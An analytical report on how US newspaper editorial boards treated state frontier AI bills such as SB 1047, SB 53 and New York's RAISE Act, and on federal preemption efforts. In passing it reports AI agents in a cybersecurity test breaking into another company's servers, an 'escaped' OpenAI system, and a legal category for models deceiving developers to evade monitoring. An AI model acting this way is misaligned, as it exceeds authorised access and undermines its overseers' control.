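# Newspaper editorial boards on state frontier AI bills and federal preemption

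## The bills, the preemption attempts and what an editorial board does

Since 2024, American state legislatures have passed bills on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which only a handful of companies can afford to train. The bills are meant to prevent catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties or very costly damage, for example from a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He signed a milder successor, SB 53, in 2025, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act the same year. Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration tried several times to replace state AI laws with federal ones, which lawyers call federal preemption. Some newspaper editorial boards urged a governor to sign a bill and others urged a veto, and several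 advised Congress on whether to override the states.

### Editorials, columns and op-eds

An editorial is an unsigned article that states a newspaper's own opinion, usually under the paper's name or "The Editorial Board". An op-ed is a signed article by an outside writer, such as a professor, legislator or company executive. A column is also signed, but its author works for the paper or writes for it regularly. Op-ed writers and columnists speak for themselves, and a paper may print an op-ed that contradicts its own editorial.

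Readers can easily miss the difference online, where all three kinds of article appear in one opinion section under similar headlines. For example, the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) is labeled "Commentary". It calls a House bill on frontier AI "the most comprehensive and strongest" federal regulation of the industry so far, and refers to an escaped OpenAI system as a "thingamajig". The article gives one journalist's opinion and does not commit the editorial board to supporting the bill, so this report does not count it as the paper's position.

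A board typically consists of the opinion editor, one or more deputies and a few editorial writers. At some papers the publisher or owner also sits on the board, or has the final say without attending. News reporters normally take no part, because most large American papers keep the newsroom and the opinion staff separate. One board can also serve several papers. The Southern California News Group's board, for example, writes editorials that run in the Orange County Register and its sister papers. Counting each paper that ran the same editorial separately would overstate how many boards took that position.

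Practice varies, and boards rarely publish their deliberations. Members usually meet to discuss the news, agree on a position and assign a writer. The writer researches the subject, sometimes interviews supporters and opponents of a bill, and drafts the piece, which the opinion editor then revises. Most boards seek rough agreement and do not hold a formal vote. Dissenters seldom publish a minority opinion, so readers usually can't tell whether an unsigned editorial reflects unanimity, rough agreement or a decision by the editor or owner. Editorials are often well under a thousand words, so a board that supports a bill of twenty-odd pages will mention two or three of its provisions at most. Readers can compare the editorial with the bill to see which provisions the board chose and whether it described them accurately.

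### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The version of SB 1047 that reached Newsom (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. It also covered companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on additional data) using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spending more than $10 million. A start-up that spent less than these amounts on training was not subject to the bill's main duties, however it used AI.

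The bill targeted "critical harm", which it defined by example. The definition covered mass casualties from the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. It included other harms of comparable gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

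Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and tampering, build a way to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. It also required yearly independent audits from 2026, and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

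The shutdown requirement covered only models and copies that the developer controlled, so a company that had published its model for anyone to download did not have to switch off copies running on other people's machines. It did have to consider, before release, what others might do by modifying the model. The penalties tied to training cost applied only to a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model at the $100 million floor, they were capped at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also ask a court for damages or an order to stop.

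An editorial on SB 1047 from early August 2024 dealt with a stricter bill than one from September. In mid-August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted amendments that replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the looser "reasonable care", dropped a proposed new regulatory agency and narrowed the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. Newsom vetoed the final text on 29 September 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*).

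Exactly a year later he signed SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's client alert, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law, and the two texts support that description. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but removes the training-cost test. Its heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and does not prohibit the release of dangerous models. It also does not require outside audits, only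 that companies describe how they approach the use of third-party assessors.

The main change is from a duty of care that a court could enforce to a duty of disclosure. The law also penalizes large developers that break their own published frameworks. But each company writes its own framework, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue that puts a company in the top tier.

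New York's law moved in the same direction after it passed. The legislature approved the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, a common arrangement in New York known as a chapter amendment. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, gives the original penalties as up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, the same sums SB 1047 would have produced at its cost floor. The amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and replaced a test based on computing power with California's revenue threshold for the largest developers. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), date Hochul's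 signature on the amendment to 27 March 2026. They stress that New York's law still differs from California's in having a much shorter reporting deadline and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to write further rules.

| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10²⁶ training operations and $100 million in training cost; fine-tuned versions above 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
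| Main duties | Shutdown capability, safety protocol, pre-release testing, yearly outside audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Published safety framework, report with each new model, summaries of internal-use risk, whistleblower protection | Safety and transparency duties close to SB 53's, plus rules from a new state office |
| Incident reporting | 72 hours, to the Attorney General | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
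| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Fate | Newsom's veto, 29 September 2024 | Newsom's signature, 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Hochul's signature, December 2025; in effect from 1 January 2027 |

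The reporting deadlines in the table are not directly comparable because the California bills attach them to different events. SB 1047 would have required developers to report anything that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm by certain routes, including a model acting without a user's request. Most of the incidents covered by SB 53 are ones in which someone has already been hurt. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. SB 53 therefore gives developers five times as long to report a considerably narrower set of events.

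Illinois added a frontier law of its own, SB 315, in July 2026.

### The attempts at federal preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. Both California texts include a clause that gives way to federal law. SB 53 also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard in place of its own incident-reporting rules. When he signed it, Newsom cited "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

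Preemption proposals differ in two ways that their labels tend to obscure. The first is whether Congress replaces the state rules it removes with federal ones. The second is whether the federal rule is a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not.

In 2025 House Republicans included a moratorium in that year's large tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting anything in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it, according to the trade news service Broadband Breakfast (*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In November House Republican leaders tried to attach preemption language to the annual defence authorisation bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress passes it nearly every year. They gave up in early December for lack of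 support.

President Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, directed the Attorney General to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme's funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House published a legislative framework on 20 March 2026 asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Under that policy, federal regulation would implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

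None of this had produced a court ruling against a state AI law by the end of November 2026, though the administration did influence what states enacted. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 act with a lighter one, before any court had decided the suits that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had brought against the 2024 act. In Utah, a frontier bill with SB 53's thresholds passed a House committee without dissent. It then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, and how much it contributed to the bill's failure is hard to establish.

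On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which ran to 269 pages according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, the draft paired preemption with federal rules. Its most contested feature was the three-year preemption of state laws reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the clause would bar states from regulating how companies build AI models before deployment, and would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, and their general privacy, consumer protection and civil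 rights laws would stand. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

The authors then split the draft. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor as of mid-September. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which some accounts call the Frontier AI Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July and that the House referred it to two committees the same day. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) also describes a federal power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic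 risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. These penalties are much heavier than any in SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

The preemption clause in that bill, Section 9(b), would bar states from creating "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53. Reports do not always distinguish this clause from the three-year freeze in the June draft. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, places the three-year limit in the Frontier AI Act, but Saxena and the earlier coverage place it in Title I of the June draft. An editorial that objects to "three years" is most likely objecting to the draft.

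Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, while a California Legislature (2025) analysis lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the sources of SB 53. On preemption, trade associations such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association have pressed for a single national standard. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and many AI safety groups have opposed them, as have 203 state lawmakers from both parties who signed a letter against the June draft. These groups do not divide the same way on every text, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* found industry, civil society and labour groups all objecting to that draft.

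The November 2026 midterm elections then changed the prospects of every pending proposal. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan released a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that turns its preemption clause into a floor, so that it would override only weaker state laws. She had not published the full text by the end of the month, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The roundup cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without him. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had issued her own framework in October.

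At the start of December 2026, Congress had not enacted a law preempting state frontier AI rules. The executive order remains in place, the White House and Cantwell frameworks are proposals, and the Trade Commission's statement was still a proposal when last reported. Obernolte said in September that he hoped to combine the House bills for a floor vote in December. Any that have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. SB 53 remains in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

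## Boards that backed state frontier AI bills

The Los Angeles Times is the only paper found whose editorial board urged passage of a state frontier AI bill. Its editorial *Why California should lead on AI regulation*, published on 22 August 2024, supported SB 1047. Newspapers also published pieces supporting the RAISE Act, but these were by outside contributors.

### The Los Angeles Times on SB 1047

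The editorial appeared before the legislature passed the bill. Eight members of Congress from California had written to Newsom the week before, asking him to veto it if it reached him, and Wiener had just accepted the mid-August amendments. The board described a duty to take "reasonable care", which is the amended wording, so it was judging something close to the text that Newsom later vetoed.

The board began its account with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which set Microsoft, Google, Meta and others racing to put out AI products. Many people who worked on the technology grew alarmed. In spring 2023, over a thousand researchers and industry figures signed a letter asking laboratories to pause work on the most advanced systems for six months, and technology executives asked lawmakers for regulation. Amid these calls, Wiener began discussing a bill with industry experts. In the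 board's account, SB 1047 gave the field what prominent people in it had requested.

The pause letter is weaker support than it looks, because a person could easily favour a six-month pause without favouring SB 1047, which would have let developers continue with tests and safeguards. The board's other expert evidence was about the bill itself. Some of the "godfathers of AI", a nickname for the pioneers of modern neural networks, had written to Newsom that the bill was "remarkably light-touch" relative to the risks. But the board also reported that researchers had joined companies and investors in opposing it, and gave no reason for trusting one group of experts over the other.

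A defender of the editorial could reply that a serious dispute among experts is already a good reason to take cheap precautions if nobody can recall a released model and the worst outcome is a mass-casualty attack. The board did ask whether anyone can put the genie back in the bottle once a technology is out, but it did not spell out this argument, which is probably the strongest version of its case. The argument works only if the precautions really are cheap.

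The board described the bill selectively. It said that developers of the most powerful models would have to adopt testing procedures and safeguards against attacks on the power grid, biological weapons and major cyberattacks, and that the Attorney General could sue those who failed to take reasonable care. It also mentioned whistleblower protection and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups and academics. It left out the bill's most demanding duties, which were the shutdown capability, the yearly outside audits and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It also left out the $100 million floor on training costs, the board's best evidence that the bill would not affect small companies.

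The members of Congress had called the bill premature and criticized its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". They wanted lawmakers to regulate uses of AI that were already hurting people, such as deepfakes in election advertising and revenge porn. The board replied that plenty of good bills dealt with those misuses, but that lawmakers still needed to anticipate later harms, "especially when experts in the field are calling for action". The board's reply addresses the objection about misplaced emphasis however likely a catastrophe is, because a legislature can pass both kinds of bill in one session.

 

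The board gave no such answer to the objection about liability. It fairly reported opponents' view that the bill wrongly held developers responsible for harm users might cause, which would lead developers to share fewer models and hurt innovation in California. This objection is harder to answer because it would apply even if everyone agreed that the risks were real. The amended bill at least partly addressed it by requiring only reasonable care and not requiring companies to shut down copies running on other people's machines. The editorial mentions neither point.

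Newsom gave his reason for the veto more than five weeks later, too late for the board to address. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, he wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large and expensive models, whatever they were used for, and ignored smaller specialised ones. The board's remark that other bills dealt with other harms partly answers this objection, but it does not address the worry that people would relax once the state had a law.

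The board next argued against waiting, noting that lawmakers were "still playing catch-up on data privacy" and still trying to curb harm on social media. The argument is appealing because a reader can accept it without believing any particular story about AI catastrophe. But harm from social media built up over years, so legislators could see which practices did damage before they wrote rules. A biological attack might give no such warning, which makes waiting more dangerous. It also makes it harder to know in advance which safeguards work, a problem the board did not discuss.

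It then accused technology leaders of publicly welcoming regulation while lobbying "fiercely" against specific proposals. This is a reason to discount what companies say about a bill's costs, but it doesn't show that the bill was good. A company can sincerely want some regulation and object to this version, and some opponents were legislators and researchers with no product to protect. Later events also complicate the charge. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported Illinois's SB 315, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026), while a trade group for other AI companies opposed it.

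In closing, the board said that federal leadership would be ideal because it would avoid a patchwork, which was its only reservation about a state law. But federal bills on privacy and children's online safety had stalled for years, and House Republicans had already said they would support no new AI regulation. California had acted first on net neutrality, privacy and online safety for children, and the board thought it should do so again. SB 1047 would press Washington to set its own standards and would serve as an "important backstop" in the meantime.

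### Other papers

Searches of the San Francisco Chronicle, the Sacramento Bee, the Mercury News, the San Diego Union-Tribune, the New York Daily News and the Albany Times Union by name found no editorial calling for a state frontier AI bill to be passed or signed. A single search on Illinois's SB 315 returned only news reports. Newsday, the Buffalo News, the New York Times and the Washington Post have not been checked, and any of them may have endorsed one of the bills.

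Signed op-eds can be mistaken for editorial board endorsements. On 14 November 2025, The Buffalo News ran *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI* (Bores and Spence, 2025) in its "Another Voice" op-ed slot. Bores is the bill's Assembly sponsor and Spence is a union president. The Albany Times Union ran a signed piece against the bill, *New York needs balance in AI*, in which Alessi, writing on behalf of the state's business incubators, warned that the bill would drive talent away. Neither piece states the position of the paper's editorial board.

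The New York Daily News board wrote about AI regulation before any of these bills existed. In *Human intelligence must rule* (2023), which the Hawaii Tribune-Herald reprinted on 8 December, the board said the federal government should prevent foreseeable abuses of AI and design penalties for the rest, with few constraints on useful applications. It wrote that the billionaires who run the industry "can't be trusted to regulate themselves". The Minneapolis Star Tribune carried the same text as *Needed: responsible AI regulation*, so anyone searching by headline could count one board twice.

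The Financial Times board commented after the SB 1047 veto. *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, quotes the board's view that safety rules would ideally be "hashed out and enacted at a federal level". The group regretted the veto and replied that states could not wait for a Congress absorbed in an election. The one sentence it quotes does not show whether the board also regretted the veto.

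No editorial regretting the veto turned up elsewhere, either. In *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen*, an American Spectator column, Greenhut claims that other media outlets were "aghast" at Newsom's decision. He cites a Politico story and a Washington Post description of the veto as a win for technology companies, but no editorial opposing the veto.

SB 53 seems to have attracted less attention than SB 1047 from editorial boards that favoured regulation. In September 2025, while SB 53 awaited Newsom's signature, Senator Scott Wiener's office published *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, which included praise from researchers, start-up founders and advocacy groups but quoted no newspaper. A year earlier, the Los Angeles Times' news report on the veto of SB 1047 had listed the paper's own editorial board among that bill's supporters, along with Elon Musk and the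 Center for AI Safety.

### Which arguments recur

Only the Los Angeles Times endorsed a bill, so its arguments can't be compared with those of other endorsers. The Daily News editorial and the sentence from the Financial Times allow a rough comparison instead. All three boards thought that Washington should ideally write the rules. The Daily News and the Los Angeles Times also distrusted companies' promises about themselves. Only the Los Angeles Times answered the charge that the risks are hypothetical, drew a lesson from privacy law and raised the backstop.

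The Los Angeles Times and Daily News boards differed mainly in their judgment of Congress. In December 2023 the Daily News board credited the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with leading the way. Eight months later the Los Angeles Times board described Congress as "unable — or unwilling" to regulate big technology companies. A board could have held the same opinion of AI's dangers on both dates and still reached different conclusions about state legislation.

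Herbert Lin's op-ed in the Los Angeles Times (2024), published four weeks after the board's editorial, made one of several advocates' arguments that the board had not used. Lin conceded that objections to SB 1047 were "not frivolous" and that the law would very likely need amending, but he wanted Newsom to sign it because a veto would signal that no regulation was acceptable until a catastrophe occurred. This was a better answer to the bill's critics than anything in the editorial, since it does not require the bill to be well drafted. It does require confidence that legislators will repair a flawed law, and Lin's prediction about the signal proved too pessimistic, because Newsom signed SB 53 a year after the veto.

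Advocates often compared AI with other industries. Bengio (2024), a pioneer of neural networks, wrote that companies should not "grade their own homework" and pointed to the rules for medicines, aircraft and food. Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047, cited the testing of electric car batteries and the requirement for seatbelts. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Wiener's office in support of SB 53, said that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. These comparisons make the absence of rules look strange, but they obscure the fact that tests for whether a model would help someone build a weapon are much less settled than tests for car batteries, whose failures regulators understand.

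The economic argument for the RAISE Act was about competition between developers. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores argued that companies that take time over safety lose ground to rivals that skip it, so even well-meaning companies cut corners. A common minimum standard removes that disadvantage, and Bores said New York had already set one for cybersecurity. The Los Angeles Times board came close to this argument when it described a race in which companies might release products before they were safe, but it did not say that a law could help the more careful companies. That point would have helped answer the claim that regulation is simply a cost to industry.

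Bengio and a commentary in CalMatters (2024), a non-profit news site, stressed that the bill covered only models that cost very large sums to train. The commentary also said that Google and Meta had made safety pledges internationally but lobbied against a bill that would codify them. The board's own complaint about lobbying was less specific. A petition on Change.org, *Governor Newsom: Lead the nation on responsible AI*, cited polling in which 77% of California voters backed the bill. The board did not appeal to public opinion.

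New York parents added child safety to the case for the RAISE Act in a letter to Hochul, which Tech Oversight (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, published on 12 December 2025. Some of them said that chatbots and social media had caused their children's deaths. The appeal was powerful but fits the bill badly, because the RAISE Act deals with deaths and damage on a much larger scale. The bill's sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, kept to the dangers it covers in their op-ed, *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, and warned of "existential risks to humanity".

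### The backstop argument

The Los Angeles Times board closes by claiming that a state law protects people for as long as Congress does nothing and also makes Congress more likely to act, two claims that require different evidence.

The first part rests on a correct prediction that Congress would be slow. More than two years after the editorial, no federal frontier AI law exists. Legislators elsewhere later reasoned as the board had. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, said that a federal approach would be best but that Congress had not taken up the issue and states "have had no choice but to step in", according to Broadband Breakfast. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5.

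The board's own examples count against the second part. California had already passed laws on privacy and children's online safety, and the board noted that federal bills on both subjects had stalled for years. Judging by these examples, a state law can remain the only protection for a long time without prompting Congress to act.

Later events are more encouraging for the board's prediction, but they don't settle it. Congress's first serious response to state AI laws was the 2025 moratorium. A year later, members of both parties were sponsoring federal safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, even though House Republicans had ruled out new AI regulation in 2024. State laws and growing concern about what the models could do probably both contributed to this change, and their effects are hard to separate.

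#### If Congress acts

The board accepted that federal standards "could supersede" state ones, so its case for a state law would end if Congress set real standards. A moratorium would not meet that condition, because it would remove state rules while Congress still had not acted, and the state law was meant as a backstop for that inaction.

The editorial gives no test for when federal standards are good enough to replace California's. Suppose Congress set a weak ceiling, requiring developers to publish a short safety statement and barring states from asking for more. Because Congress would have acted, the board's stated reason for the state law would be gone, yet people might have less protection than before. A board relying on this argument would need a test, for instance that the federal duties and penalties be at least as strong as those they replace.

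Enforcement is another reason to keep state laws after Congress has legislated. A federal statute protects people only if federal officials enforce it, and an administration that dislikes the rules can decline to. Under a federal floor, a state attorney general could still enforce the state's own law, but under a ceiling the state could act only if Congress let it enforce the federal rules. This argument goes further than the board did, because it treats the states as permanent second enforcers.

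#### If states copy one another

The three enacted laws are similar. People who had seen the document told Axios that Hochul's office had crossed out the original RAISE Act and substituted text that resembled SB 53 almost word for word (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) calls the convergence "overwhelming" and describes the remaining differences between the two laws as minor but meaningful. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, finds that all three states' laws include transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

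An exact copy of another state's law adds little protection. New Yorkers can already read the safety frameworks that developers publish to comply with SB 53. A second state's law does add another attorney general who can sue, and some backup if one legislature weakens its law, as Colorado's did in 2026. The backup helps less against a constitutional challenge, because a ruling that strikes down one law would probably give other courts a reason to strike down its copies.

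The extra protection comes from differences between the laws. One is New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents, which Pozza and colleagues say creates another unique state standard. Illinois went further on audits by requiring one from a third party every year, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), and TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments. Each addition strengthens the backstop but also slightly worsens the patchwork that the Los Angeles Times board hoped federal law would avoid.

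When states copy one another's laws, they also weaken the pressure on Congress. Companies press for a federal law partly because differing state rules are expensive, so some have less reason to lobby when the rules match. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Vows to Sign AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed SB 315, said the three states were beginning to create "a de facto national framework", and called this positive. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states hold about 40% of the American AI market with 20% of the population. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) had already described New York and California as setting de facto rules for the country.

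Opponents object to one state's law becoming the national standard. Greenhut complained that SB 1047 would have done so, and asked whether the country should let "the nation's most progressive Legislature" write rules for everyone. Supporters of the backstop argument have no good reply on democratic grounds, since most Americans cannot vote for California's legislators. They can only say that the alternative for now is no rule at all, and that Congress can replace the state's rule whenever it agrees on a better one.

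#### If the state law misses the danger

In July 2026, while SB 53 was in force, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. About 700 agents joined the attack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. States that copy SB 53's definitions of an incident will copy this gap, which will make their laws less useful as a backstop.

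SB 1047's broader reporting duty might have covered agents acting on their own, though OpenAI could have disputed whether a break-in at one company raised the risk of critical harm. The bill that the Los Angeles Times board endorsed was therefore, at least on paper, a stronger safeguard than the one California eventually enacted.

In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting*, 2026). In November he asked for quick action on proposals for outside oversight of large developers and emergency shutdown powers for the state (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, 2026). Wiblin, who supports the proposals and wants some of them to go further, writes in *California has a solid plan to stop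 rogue AI* that they would also let the state cap the computing power a company devotes to having AI systems do AI research. He thinks Congress is unlikely to override California soon and sees a court challenge as the bigger risk.

The proposals are recommendations to California's legislature, which returns on 7 December. If it adopts them, the state's rules will be far stricter than those of New York and Illinois, and companies that were content with three similar state laws will have a new reason to ask Congress for a single federal law.

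## Boards that opposed state frontier AI bills

Newspaper editorial boards account for very little of the opposition on record to SB 1047. The Southern California News Group's board appears to have supported Newsom's veto, but the only evidence is a single clause by a columnist writing elsewhere. Searches found no editorial that urged a governor to veto a state frontier bill. Trade associations, companies and columnists argued at length for rejecting SB 1047, and the Los Angeles Times board reported some of their objections when it endorsed the bill.

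### The Southern California News Group

Newsom signed some narrower AI bills in the weeks before he vetoed SB 1047. According to Brookings (2024), several of them regulate AI in elections and the entertainment industry. In his American Spectator column on the veto, Greenhut called some of the new laws "dubious" but said that, "as a Southern California News Group editorial explained", they at least dealt with actual problems and not imaginary ones.

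Greenhut gave no headline or date for the editorial and did not quote it, and repeated searches did not find it. If "imaginary" was the board's word, the board was dismissing the dangers that SB 1047 addressed. But the word may be Greenhut's, in which case the board may have said only that the new laws tackled problems people already had, much as the Los Angeles Times board thought about bills on deepfakes. Greenhut cited the editorial in a column celebrating the veto, so the board probably welcomed Newsom's decision, but Greenhut did not report its verdict on the veto or any advice it gave Newsom beforehand.

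He also has a stake in the dispute. He works for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that published a coalition letter asking Newsom for a veto, and he has long written for the News Group's papers.

If his paraphrase is fair, the board wanted, instead of SB 1047, separate laws against harms that have already appeared. The Los Angeles Times board wanted those laws too, so the two boards would have differed on whether such laws were a reason not to pass a bill on catastrophic harm.

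### Other papers

A single search for each paper found no editorial on SB 1047 in the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post or Bloomberg, none on the RAISE Act in the New York Post, and none on Illinois's SB 315 in the Chicago Tribune. One search can easily miss an editorial, especially one behind a paywall. This report has not checked the San Diego Union-Tribune or the Washington Examiner for opposing editorials, or any paper for editorials against SB 53.

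On 15 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal's board attacked a New York AI policy other than the RAISE Act. Its editorial, "New York's Data Center Self-Sabotage", was about the state's temporary pause on new data centers that use 50 megawatts or more. This report relies for its account of the editorial on Governor Hochul's published reply, *How New York Will Get AI Data Centers Right*, in which she said the board had misunderstood both the decision and its rationale. A board could consistently oppose the pause, which concerns electricity prices and local communities, and accept the RAISE Act, which concerns the safety of models.

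There is so little from the boards themselves that this section draws the case against the bills from the people who campaigned against them. An opposing board could have made these arguments, but they are not evidence of any paper's position.

### Speculative harm

Greenhut quoted a letter to Newsom in which a group of technology associations called the harms from mass-casualty attacks in SB 1047 "theoretical" and the damage to California's innovation economy "all too real". NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, also objected to rules based on "hypothetical risks" in *Flicking the Kill Switch on California's AI Leadership*. Greenhut borrowed a joke from Representative Obernolte about an army of robots with red laser eyes. Obernolte thought the real hazards were deepfakes, government surveillance and foreign manipulation of public opinion.

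Part of this objection is that catastrophes are too unlikely to justify a law. The Los Angeles Times board had answered that lawmakers must anticipate later harms. Wiener replied that the dangers were not science fiction, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster.

NetChoice also made a better argument, that nobody yet knew enough to write good safeguards. Safety research was changing quickly, it said, and the bill put "the cart before the horse". The board's reply doesn't answer this, because someone can take catastrophe seriously and still accept NetChoice's point. SB 1047 did allow for ignorance to some extent, by having each company write its own safety protocol and holding it to a standard of reasonable care. But a company could not be sure its tests were good enough until a court ruled. Specifying the tests in the bill would have removed that uncertainty but might have written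 poor tests into law.

In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's method. Anyone who welcomed the veto because they considered the harms speculative was therefore relying on an argument he had rejected.

The objection has also weakened over time. Illinois Representative Daniel Didech, the sponsor of SB 315, said in 2026 that there had already been an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an attack on a municipal water and drainage utility in which the attackers used AI, WTOP News reported. He also alluded to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had said was too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public. These examples show that people have misused AI and that companies now treat some capabilities as dangerous, but not that a model has caused harm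 on the scale described in the bills, since the shooting may have been possible without AI. Obernolte's position also shifted, and in 2026 he co-wrote the federal draft that contained safety rules for frontier developers.

### Who should answer for misuse

NetChoice complained that SB 1047 "holds developers—not criminals—liable for misuse". The strongest form of this objection is that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a chemistry textbook, which people use for many purposes its maker cannot foresee, and that a developer held liable for its worst users would restrict everyone else.

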